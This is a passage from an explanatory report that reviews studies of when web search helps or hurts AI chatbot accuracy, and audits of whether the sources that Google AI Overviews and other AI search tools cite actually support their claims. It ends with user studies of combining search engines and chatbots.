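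One search was often not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 53.5% right with a limit of one search and 82% with a limit of five, but only 67% with a limit of seven. Gemini 3 Pro's score also fell and then rose again as the limit increased, so any single score could be off by ten points or more.

Facts that have changed pose a different problem from news, because the model has already learned an old answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, such as a footballer's club, a company's quarterly revenue or a clause on a drug label. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, correctly answered 23% of the open questions it attempted without search and 94% of those it attempted with search. When asked whether a statement was accurate, Luna was right 56% of the time without search, little better than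 chance, and 97.5% of the time with it. Search raised the accuracy of six other model set-ups on such statements by 27 to 42 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 got 72% of FreshQA right with no internet access, because many answers in this older set of time-sensitive questions change slowly. Gains from search on such a test understate how much search helps with questions about news.

### Obscure facts, and facts the model already knows

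*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tests models on questions they can answer from their training and on questions outside their knowledge. Without search, the models answered 98.5% to 99.5% of the first group correctly, so search could add almost nothing. They answered only 19% to 39% of the second group correctly, partly because they often declined to answer. Search raised GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast to 83% on the second group and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 59%, but Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, often searched and still declined to answer.

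Search also helps when the answer is in a specialist table. The code that governs shipping dangerous goods by sea includes a long list of substances and the rules for each. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) reports that search added an average of 25 points for three small commercial models when they looked up entries in that list. The cost of such gains varied widely, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, search multiplied the cost by 538 and added only 5.6 points.

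Even with search, language models are less accurate on obscure facts than on well-known ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested whether models could write correct reference entries for scientific papers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash searched for more than 97% of the recent papers but got only 65% of the details right. GPT-5 didn't search for 49 entries, nearly all for popular papers, and got 85% of those details right.

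### Where the gain is small or negative

Search helps less when the hard part is working out the answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level academic questions, and few web pages state the answers. Zhang and colleagues note that search raised GPT-5's score on it only from 24.8% to 30.7%.

Search does not always improve answers to medical questions. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, found no significant improvement from search for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Search sometimes caused models to leave out correct material. With search on, one model omitted the phases of a clinical trial that it had described accurately with search off. The earlier study of yes-or-no health questions was also inconclusive about whether adding search results helped the stronger models.

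*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which web search generally made four models' numerical estimates worse. Estimates made with search were better than those made without it only 39.8% of the time. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, improved, and its gain could have been due to chance. The experiment used only 25 questions from each dataset. Search did the most harm on personality scores and health survey data, perhaps because the web has many figures for slightly different groups of people.

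### A thousand real requests

Researchers choose test questions to be difficult, so gains on them may not carry over to everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines everyday use through 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who downloaded their chat histories using their right under European data protection law. In these conversations, ChatGPT searched the web in about 6% of its replies, a share that has risen over time. Requests about travel, shopping and weather often led to a search, while programming and maths seldom did.

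The researchers then took 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally triggered a web search. They sent all 1,000 to four models that could decide whether to search. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the messages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Whenever a model had searched, the researchers had it answer the same message again with search off. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored every answer from 1 to 5 on whether it was factually correct, covered the whole request and kept to the point. The table gives the average score without search and then with it.

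| Model | Messages it searched for | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 → 3.50 | 2.56 → 3.52 | 3.26 → 4.06 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 → 3.81 | 3.57 → 4.13 | 4.18 → 4.24 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 → 3.13 | 2.91 → 3.50 | 3.48 → 3.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 → 3.29 | 3.30 → 3.47 | 3.85 → 3.72 |

Search made answers more factual for three of the models and slightly less factual for Claude. GPT-5.3-chat had the largest gain, but it searched for so few messages that it may have picked only those it was least able to answer without search. If its answers to the other messages did not change, its average gain over all 1,000 messages would be about 0.10 points, compared with 0.39 for Grok.

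Grok searched almost as often as Claude and gained half a point, so searching too readily doesn't explain Claude's result. Claude's search tool may be part of the reason. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube were among the most frequent sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's search results but never appeared in Claude's. An earlier Claude model also did much worse with Anthropic's own search tool in the news test. Neither finding shows what went wrong on these messages.

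Models differ in how often they search partly because companies give them different instructions. When Amani and colleagues gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched the web in response to 478 messages instead of 634.

All four models scored higher on the messages they chose not to search for, with factuality between 3.85 and 4.42. Amani and colleagues conclude that the models are good at judging when they don't need to search. The evidence is indirect, because those messages were different and probably easier, and nobody tested whether search would have improved the answers.

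#### How far to trust the scores

Luna, the model that scored the answers, had only the user's message and the answer, with no correct answer to compare against. Walters and colleagues found that without search, Luna could barely tell true statements about recent changes from outdated ones. It may therefore have marked some up-to-date answers as wrong, which would hide part of the gain from search.

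Three of the researchers also scored 30 answers by hand. On factuality, the judge came within one point of their median score 67% of the time. This is modest agreement, since two scores picked at random from 1 to 5 would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The researchers were within a point of each other on 87% of the answers, but a stricter measure, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.005 for factuality. Amani and colleagues point out that this can happen when some raters are consistently more generous than others.

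The differences in factuality are statistically significant, but the significance tests don't account for errors by the judge. Claude's drop of 0.12 is too small to rely on. The gains of 0.5 to 0.7 for the other models are more believable, especially since completeness rose by about as much.

In a separate check, the researchers split answers into individual claims and had a model with web access rate each one. In the ChatGPT conversations, claims supported by the page cited beside them averaged 3.47, and claims that no retrieved page supported averaged 2.84. The unsupported claims, at least 15% of the total, probably came from the model's training rather than the search.

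### What users reward

On the public website Search Arena, people typed a request, saw answers from two unnamed AI search models side by side and voted for the one they preferred. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from the site between March and May 2025. Only 19% of the requests were for a single fact, and the rest were for things such as an analysis, a recommendation or a summary of several sources.

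The researchers also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without search, in both Search Arena and Text Arena, its counterpart for ordinary chatbots. Text Arena users generally don't expect answers to draw on the web.

| Setting | Votes | Preferred the answer with search | Preferred the answer without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Arena | 544 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Search Arena | 315 | 40% | 29% | 31% |

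Search made no significant difference overall in Text Arena, but users preferred the answer with search when they wanted a fact (p = 0.012). They leaned towards the answer without search when they wanted the model to rework a text, though that result could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

The result from Search Arena is harder to interpret. Text Arena compared Gemini with and without search, but in Search Arena the version without search faced several other models, which may have been better or worse for reasons unrelated to search. Those models could also show citations, which win votes.

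Miroyan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to users' votes. It scores each answer based on the language model that wrote it and on features such as length, then uses the difference between two scores to predict the odds that one answer beats the other. Longer answers did better (a coefficient of 0.33), as did answers with more citations (0.21). Citations to pages that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and citations to irrelevant pages had 0.27, so users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations to pages that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

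Users also favoured answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media over those that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too long and general, or too slow to reflect the news. These correlations don't prove that adding a link would win a vote, but they make a vote for AI search weak evidence that its answer was more accurate.

### How retrieved text leads to wrong answers

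#### Irrelevant pages

Search results can override what a model already knows. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 254 questions for which search results are conflicting or useless. DeepSeek-R1 got 22.4% of them right without search and 11.0% with Google's results pasted into its input. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, so the results must have led it away from facts it had learned in training.

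When no search result contained the right answer, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 10.9% to 8.2%, a difference of only a few questions. But when correct and misleading results appeared together, its accuracy stayed at 13.9%.

Newer models do much better with search. It raised GPT-5's score on the same questions from 37.8% to 63.8%, and GPT-5 mini's from 16.9% to 60.2%. These scores are not exactly comparable with DeepSeek-R1's, because the GPT-5 models used ChatGPT's search tool while DeepSeek-R1 received a fixed set of search results. The questions were also public before the GPT-5 tests, so those models may have found the answers online.

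#### Passages that do not contain the answer

A passage can be on the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. For example, a page that gives the birthplace of someone's mother is not sufficient for a question about where that person was born. On one test of questions that require several facts, 55% of the sets of passages were insufficient.

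The best models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) usually answered correctly when the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. When the passages lacked that information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. But leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient passages, because they could fill gaps from training. Making them decline whenever the passages were insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

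#### Questions that have no answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but made the models less likely to handle the unanswerable ones correctly. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others assumed something false, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or left out a necessary detail, such as which Georgia the user meant. The right response to these is to decline, point out the problem or ask for clarification.

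| Type of unanswerable question | Handled correctly without search | Handled correctly with search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing detail | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Much of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose score on false premises dropped from 83.4% to 33.7%. Without it, the harm is modest, with an average drop of about 4 points each for false premises and missing details, and no drop for unknown answers.

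A search for tigers' eggs returns pages about tigers and pages about eggs, and the model has to detect that none of them supports the question's premise. Models declined to answer more often when a retrieved page itself showed that the question had no answer.

When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search more, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while its handling of unanswerable ones kept getting worse. Across the nine models, search doubled the computation used per correct response.

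#### Sources that contradict each other or the model

Telling a model to decline unless the evidence is good prevents only some errors. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test that replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), small models told to decline did so reliably when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. A passage with a false answer still counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, so checking whether the passages contain an answer won't detect this error. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* also cites a 2026 benchmark in which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

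In the reverse case, the page is right but the model keeps to an old answer. Walters and colleagues tested this with footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs. They gave three open models a list of facts that named the old club, together with the player's current Wikipedia page. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and the researchers estimated how strongly each layer favoured each club. When qwen3-8b, a small model, got the answer wrong, some of its later layers favoured the new club but the last few favoured the old one, so the page had affected the model's calculations without changing its answer.

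These measurements show how the two answers compete, but not why the old one wins. The old club's name was also in the model's input, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of training.

#### Poor or outdated pages near the top

A search engine may not rank the best page highly. Walters and colleagues built a list of ten search results for each of 223 facts. For 62 of the facts, the page that answered the question was not in the top ten, so they had to add it for the models to find it. For the facts about athletes, 70% of the lists included an excerpt that gave the athlete's former club.

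Models often answer from these excerpts alone. Luna opened no page in 54% of cases when using OpenAI's search tool. On August 8, 2026, the researchers asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's own website, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article from the site. Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive on March 1.

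Across seven set-ups that used the same lists of search results, 6.4% of answers based only on excerpts were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers where the model opened and cited a page. Part of that gap could arise because models open pages for different questions than the ones they answer from excerpts. In a more direct test, Google's open model Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to choose among search results, but none when the researchers put the right page in its input.

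Qwen3-8b did worse with search than with no evidence, accepting 16 of 49 outdated claims with search and 1 of 50 without it. Every claim in this test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, but the search results clearly made qwen3-8b more likely to accept false claims.

### The gain by query type

In the table, the gain is the change in a model's performance when it can search the web.

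| Query type | Gain from search | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recent or changed facts | Large: 40 to 75 points for the strongest models | Strong: Zhang and colleagues, Walters and colleagues |
| Obscure facts | Large for models that search well, none for some older ones | Moderate: *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* |
| Well-known, stable facts | Almost none | Strong: models already get about 99% right |
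| Expert reasoning | Small: 6 points | Weak: one model from 2025 |
| Specialist medical questions | None detected | Weak to moderate: *PanCanBench*, two models from 2025 |
| Facts with misleading search results | From −11 to +43 points, depending on the model | Moderate: Pham and colleagues |
| False premise or missing detail | Negative: about 4 points for most models | Moderate: Xie and colleagues |
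| Numerical estimates | Negative for two of four models | Weak: a small preliminary experiment |
| Reworking a text the user supplies | None, or slightly negative | Weak: votes, not accuracy |
| Local and service queries | Unknown | None of these studies scored them separately |

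## Do the sources cited by AI search support what it says?

AI search sometimes cites pages that don't support its statements. Researchers who checked the cited pages, mostly for Google's AI Overviews, found support for 57% to 89% of the statements they could check, depending on the method and the questions. Readers naturally take a link as a sign that the page contains the same information. Voters on Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so competing for users' votes gives developers little reason to fix unsupported citations.

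### How researchers measure support

A citation supports a claim if the cited page states what the answer attributes to it. To measure this, researchers split each answer into single claims, because one sentence can contain several facts. They download the cited pages and judge whether the text backs each claim. An audit can cover thousands of answers, so a language model usually does the splitting and judging, and people check a sample of its work.

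The largest audit of AI Overviews is by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sorted 98,020 claims under five labels:

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim itself | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Something broader or less specific | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
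| Ambiguous | Conflicting statements | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 (another page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | The opposite | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

The researchers count the first two labels as supported and the other three as unsupported. By that count, 11.0% of claims are unsupported.

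Whether the cited pages support a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets even though none of the cited pages mentions it. False claims can also have support. Grossman, Liu and colleagues, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua some hours before the fight. The AI Overview named Paul and cited several pages, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that he had won.

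Headlines often blur the difference between factual errors and sourcing problems. For example, Josh Bersin's 2025 article is titled *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers*, but the BBC's 45% covers answers with any significant problem, including a missing or misleading source.

### One claim in nine

Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the trending US searches in 19 categories from Google Trends. They ran each one in a fresh browser with no history, for a total of 55,393 searches. Just over half were about sport and 15% about entertainment, while only 278 were about health.

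An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. It appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. The rate was 84% for questions beginning with "how" and 48% for those beginning with "who". By topic, it was 7.5% for politics, 26.6% for health and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure.

These rates are low because trending searches are often about events still in progress. Grossman and colleagues found Overviews for 51.5% of a sample of ordinary searches in December 2025 but for only 8.1% of trending ones. The one-in-nine figure is therefore more representative of summaries about sport, entertainment and news than of those people see on an average day.

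Xu and colleagues could check 7,491 Overviews, with about 13 claims in each. Every claim had support in 42% of them. If unsupported claims were spread at random, only about 22% would be fully supported, so the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of them. In 2.7% of Overviews, fewer than half the claims had support.

The 11% may be too high. The researchers did not download pages from social media and video sites, so a claim based on a YouTube video counted as unsupported. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from Overviews that cited at least one such site. If all of those claims were supported, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Weather searches also distort the result, because their Overviews seem to draw on live data and the cited forecasts had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them.

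Other features of the method make the figure too low. The model that split the answers missed about 17% of the facts in them, and nobody checked those. The researchers also counted a claim as supported if any page the Overview cited backed it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page.

The judging model agreed with people on 98 of the 100 verdicts the researchers checked by hand, so the main doubts about the result concern what the model had to read rather than how well it judged.

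### Why a health audit found much less support

In the same audit, health had the highest support of any category, at 94.8%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reported a very different result six months later. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, on September 16 to 18, 2026, and an Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

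A model called HallOumi judged that the cited sources supported 47.1% of the statements with citations. It was stricter than people, so the researchers used a hand-marked sample to correct the figure to 56.7%, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

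A third audit falls between these two. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times using questions from SimpleQA.

| Audit | Searches | Text that could support a claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, spring 2026 | Full text of every page the Overview cited | 89% of claims |
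| Webb | 1,609 obscure factual questions, early 2026 | Only the passages that the links pointed to | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | Pages cited for that statement | 57% of statements |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because their questions were harder and the judging models differed. Difficulty can explain only part of it, because support in their data fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex. The rule about what counts as a source probably explains more. Webb's test failed any claim whose support was elsewhere on the page, and the health audit failed any claim whose support was on another page in the list. The health audit also judged statements that could contain several facts, so one unsupported fact may have failed the whole statement.

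The stricter rules are closer to how readers check claims. Someone checking a sentence follows the link beside it and is unlikely to read all eight or so sources, so their chance of finding the claim there is probably closer to two in three than nine in ten.

#### Support and accuracy

Webb's test shows that an answer's accuracy and its support from sources can differ widely. About 91% of the Overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and free of unsupported claims. In the Overviews with the wrong answer, about half the claims still had support. Oumi sells tools for building models such as the judge it used, so it has a commercial interest in the result. According to Webb, Google objected that SimpleQA does not represent real searches and has errors in its answer key.

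The health audit tested the link between support and accuracy directly, because physicians wrote marking criteria for every HealthBench question. When GPT-4.1 marked the Overviews against these criteria, the Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, which reflects how much a short summary leaves out. Physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid in 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained such a claim.

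Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). The 320 Overviews with no sources scored 40.4%, and those with sources scored 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the model may write mostly from its training or find links to match an answer it has already produced. Testing these explanations would require running the same model with search switched off.

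Amani and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT conversations, did find that claims were rated more factual when the cited page supported them. They compared individual claims, while the health audit compared whole answers, so both results can be true. A well-supported answer can still omit a warning the patient needs, and physicians rate it lower for that.

### Where the sources come from

Google describes the sources of its AI Overviews as top web results. If so, the Overview and the list of links below it should share many pages. On December 7 and 8, 2025, Grossman and colleagues tested this with 11,500 queries, including real searches, shopping queries, debate topics and "near me" requests. They compared the links in Google's ordinary results, in its AI Overviews and in answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with search turned on.

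One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of pages that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of nine links with three in common contain 15 different pages, so their similarity is only 3/15, or 0.20, even though a third of the links in each list match.

The other measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), gives more weight to agreement near the top:

RBO = 0.1 × Σ 0.9^(d − 1) × (share of the top d links that both lists contain)

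The sum runs over every depth d, starting from 1. Two lists that share only their first link score 0.26, and two that share only their tenth link score 0.02. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

| Lists compared | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overview and Google's links | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemini and Google's links | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AI Overview and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Google's links, same query twice | 0.78 | 0.86 |
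| AI Overview, same query twice | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The last three rows come from a smaller test of 100 queries. Chance variation can't explain the low overlap, because each system's results overlap far more between its own repeated runs than with the other systems' results. The Overview and Gemini are the least alike, although both run on Google's models. Overlap between Overviews and ordinary links was highest for debate topics (a Jaccard similarity of 0.24) and lowest for shopping queries (0.08).

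Some of the difference reflects publishers' choices. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and the New York Times, all of which block the crawler Google uses to gather material for Gemini. AI Overviews may still use these sites, but cited them less often than ordinary search did.

Different sources can still lead to much the same content. In their October 2025 comparison, Kirsten and colleagues found that 27% of the websites behind an Overview were not among Google's first 100 results. They also ran their queries twice, about two months apart. The Jaccard similarity between the two runs' links was 0.45 for Google and 0.18 for the Overviews, yet the topics each system covered hardly changed.

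#### Are the sources any good?

Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using published ratings of news sites' credibility. Sites cited in Google's AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page. Much of the gap comes from social media and video sites, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the Overviews' sources. When the researchers compared the Overviews with only the first three links, the links scored 0.75 and the Overviews 0.74. Most people look mainly at the top of the page, so for them the two are about equal. The averages are somewhat uncertain because the ratings covered only 60% of the Overviews' sources.

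For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues scored pages on six criteria, such as whether they name a qualified author and disclose their funding. Google's top five links did better than the sources cited in its AI Overviews on four of the six, but the differences were small, at most 0.19 standard deviations. The Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD, and fewer government and academic sites.

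AI systems may favour text written by AI. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined Overviews for queries where a mistake could affect someone's health or money. The Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even when both had the same search rank.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an Overview's sources had little to do with whether its claims matched them. Citing better sources would therefore not necessarily improve support, since a model can misreport a good page as easily as a poor one.

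### Answers that change from day to day

Most audits record each answer once, but AI search can give a different answer to the same question later. According to TechSpot, Google sometimes generates different Overviews for the same query seconds apart. When Grossman and colleagues changed "what is" to "what's" or added a question mark, the similarity (rank-biased overlap) of the Overviews' sources fell from 0.69 to 0.49, and that of Google's links fell from 0.86 to 0.74. The Overviews' text also changed more when their sources changed.

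Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, has tested whether such changes affect accuracy. In a trial reported in August 2026, it asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims spreading online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity had published its fact-checks. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports a total of "dozens of major errors". The errors made after publication are more worrying, because a correction was by then available on the web.

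The charity Full Fact then asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

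Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. A few answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Asking the same questions for ten weeks measures consistency well, but 22 questions are too few to show how often chatbots err in general. A person who asks once can't tell whether the answer would be different on another day.

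#### What repeated tests show

In a much-cited test from March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article's title, publisher, date and web address. The tools together answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The task particularly suits conventional search engines, because word matching works best for finding exact passages. The test measured how well the tools of early 2025 could trace a quotation, so it is a poor guide to whether current tools' sources support their claims.

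Repeated tests show uneven progress. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. In August 2025, the chatbots repeated falsehoods in about 35% of their answers on average, according to Euronews (2025). The rate was 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini and 40% for ChatGPT. Perplexity's rate rose from zero in 2024 to 46%, while Mistral's stayed at 37%. By January 2026, the average for 11 chatbots was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard used ten false claims in January, so some of the fall could come from easier questions.

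Oumi made a closer comparison by putting the same 158 questions to Overviews running on Gemini 2 and later on Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight questions that could be due to chance. The share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, which is harder to attribute to chance, so the newer model did not bring better citations in this test.

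### Do readers open the links?

Poor citations matter more because most readers don't check them. In the browsing records, people seldom followed ChatGPT's links, and Yazan and colleagues found that people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Agnoli and colleagues cite research by Pew in which people who saw an Overview clicked on fewer search results and rarely checked the summary against its sources.

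Checking an Overview is also laborious. It typically cites eight pages and contains about 13 claims. According to Grossman and colleagues, Google shows only three of the sources until the user clicks for more. Checking every claim would take more reading than a conventional search usually does, so the summary would no longer save time. A person with one important question can do better by checking only the claim they intend to act on.

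Links can also make people trust an answer more without making them check it. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people trusted a language model's answers more when they came with citations. But experts who compared Bing Chat, Perplexity and YouChat with Google found faults in the AI tools, such as selective use of sources and statements credited to the wrong page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues presented that study at the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The tools were earlier ones, and experts questioning a tool for a study are more alert than ordinary users.

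Readers can catch only some mistakes by opening the cited source. The page on Artemis II shows that the spacecraft does not orbit the Moon. But the satirical post about the boxing match makes the same claim as the Overview, so a reader would need to recognise the account as satire or check another source to catch the error.

A Munich court found Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Google had argued that it warns users about possible errors and that they can check the answers themselves.

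### How often does ordinary search mislead people?

One reasonable criticism of these audits is that they lack a human baseline. An unsupported rate of 11% is hard to judge without knowing how often people misread pages, skip the relevant paragraph or trust poor websites. The Decoder made this point about a BBC test of AI assistants and suggested that future studies also measure how often humans make similar mistakes.

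AI search and conventional search can't be compared on citation support, because a list of links contains few claims of its own. Its excerpts usually come straight from the pages, so they nearly always match. In conventional search, readers draw their own conclusions from the pages, so the comparable error is believing something that the page does not contain.

In the experiments described earlier, some people did this, such as the Google users who copied the wrong name from a page about the first woman in space. But people who used links to choose between SUVs rarely made mistakes, even on the pair that about half of the chatbot's users got wrong. So the rate of human error depends heavily on the task. Neither experiment used AI search.

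Web pages can also be wrong, as some were in Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' study of health questions. An AI summary that reported those pages accurately would repeat their errors, even though its citations fully supported it.

The audits need to put the same questions to chatbots and search engines and mark the results in the same way. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that came close to this. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. NPR concluded that the chatbots "did surprisingly well".

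The health audit could provide a larger baseline, because Agnoli and colleagues collected Google's top five links for every question. They applied the physicians' criteria only to the Overviews, but marking the linked pages the same way would show whether an Overview omits more, or contains more harmful advice, than the pages it displaces. That comparison would still assume that people read all five pages, so a full one would also have to test what readers remember and believe afterwards.

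## Do people do better with search and a chatbot together than with one of them?

People with both a search engine and a chatbot can use one to check the other, or ask the chatbot for a technical term and then search for it. Browsing records show that people often use both in one sitting, but not whether this helps them. To show that combining the tools helps, a study has to find that people with both do better than people with only the better one on the same questions. Few studies make that comparison. Many compare the pair only with a search engine, so a chatbot alone might have done just as well.

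### A chatbot beside the search results

Yang, Urgo and colleagues (2025), in *Search+Chat*, gave 40 people up to 40 minutes to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half used a search page with results from Bing. The other half used the same page with a GPT-3.5 chatbot beside it that had no web search. Everyone took an 18-question test before the task, right after it and a week later.

The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that each person achieved:

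gain = (score afterwards − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has a gain of 0.5. The median gain straight after the task was 0.47 with the chatbot and 0.26 without it (p = 0.067). A week later, the medians were 0.38 and 0.17 (p = 0.208). Both differences favour combining search with a chatbot, but either could be due to chance.

The chatbot group also started lower, with a median first score of 50% against 61% in the other group. Starting at 50% and gaining 0.47 gives a final score of about 74%, while starting at 61% and gaining 0.26 gives about 71%. These medians don't belong to the same individuals, so the calculation is only a guide, but it suggests that much of the chatbot group's larger gain was catching up.

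People with the chatbot clicked on about half as many search results (a median of 5, compared with 9.5) and spent 13 minutes reading web pages instead of 21. Two of them opened no search results. Even so, the two groups found the task about equally difficult and felt they had learned about as much.

Eleven of the 20 people with the chatbot said it saved them time and energy, and eight said its answers were easy to understand. They gave it a median trustworthiness rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 6.5 for the search results. Yet nine said they had used it to verify things, including one who checked Britannica's account of osmosis against it.

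### What people asked each tool

Yang and colleagues also sorted the 301 queries that the chatbot group typed. These are the types that people sent to one tool significantly more often than to the other:

| What the query asked for | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| An overview of a concept | 39 | 22 |
| A definition | 13 | 2 |
| A picture or video | 12 | 2 |
| Practice questions | 9 | 2 |
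| An explanation | 17 | 54 |
| Whether an idea is right | 10 | 21 |
| An example | 7 | 17 |
| Ideas for what to look up next | 0 | 6 |
| A simpler version | 0 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that the tools played complementary roles. For pictures and explanations, the pattern matches what each tool can do, since the chatbot produced only text. The result for overviews and definitions is less reliable because the software also sent every search query to the chatbot, which replied with a paragraph of background. A person who typed "diffusion" into the search box therefore got both tools' answers and had no reason to ask the chatbot separately.

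### Checking one tool against the other

In an earlier study in 2023, Robert Capra and Jaime Arguello, two members of the same team, watched ten students use a similar page for three complex search tasks. The students said they distrusted the chatbot, but they copied its text and used it in their searches. When an answer mixed facts they knew with facts they didn't, the familiar ones made them trust the rest, an effect Capra and Arguello called "trust transference".

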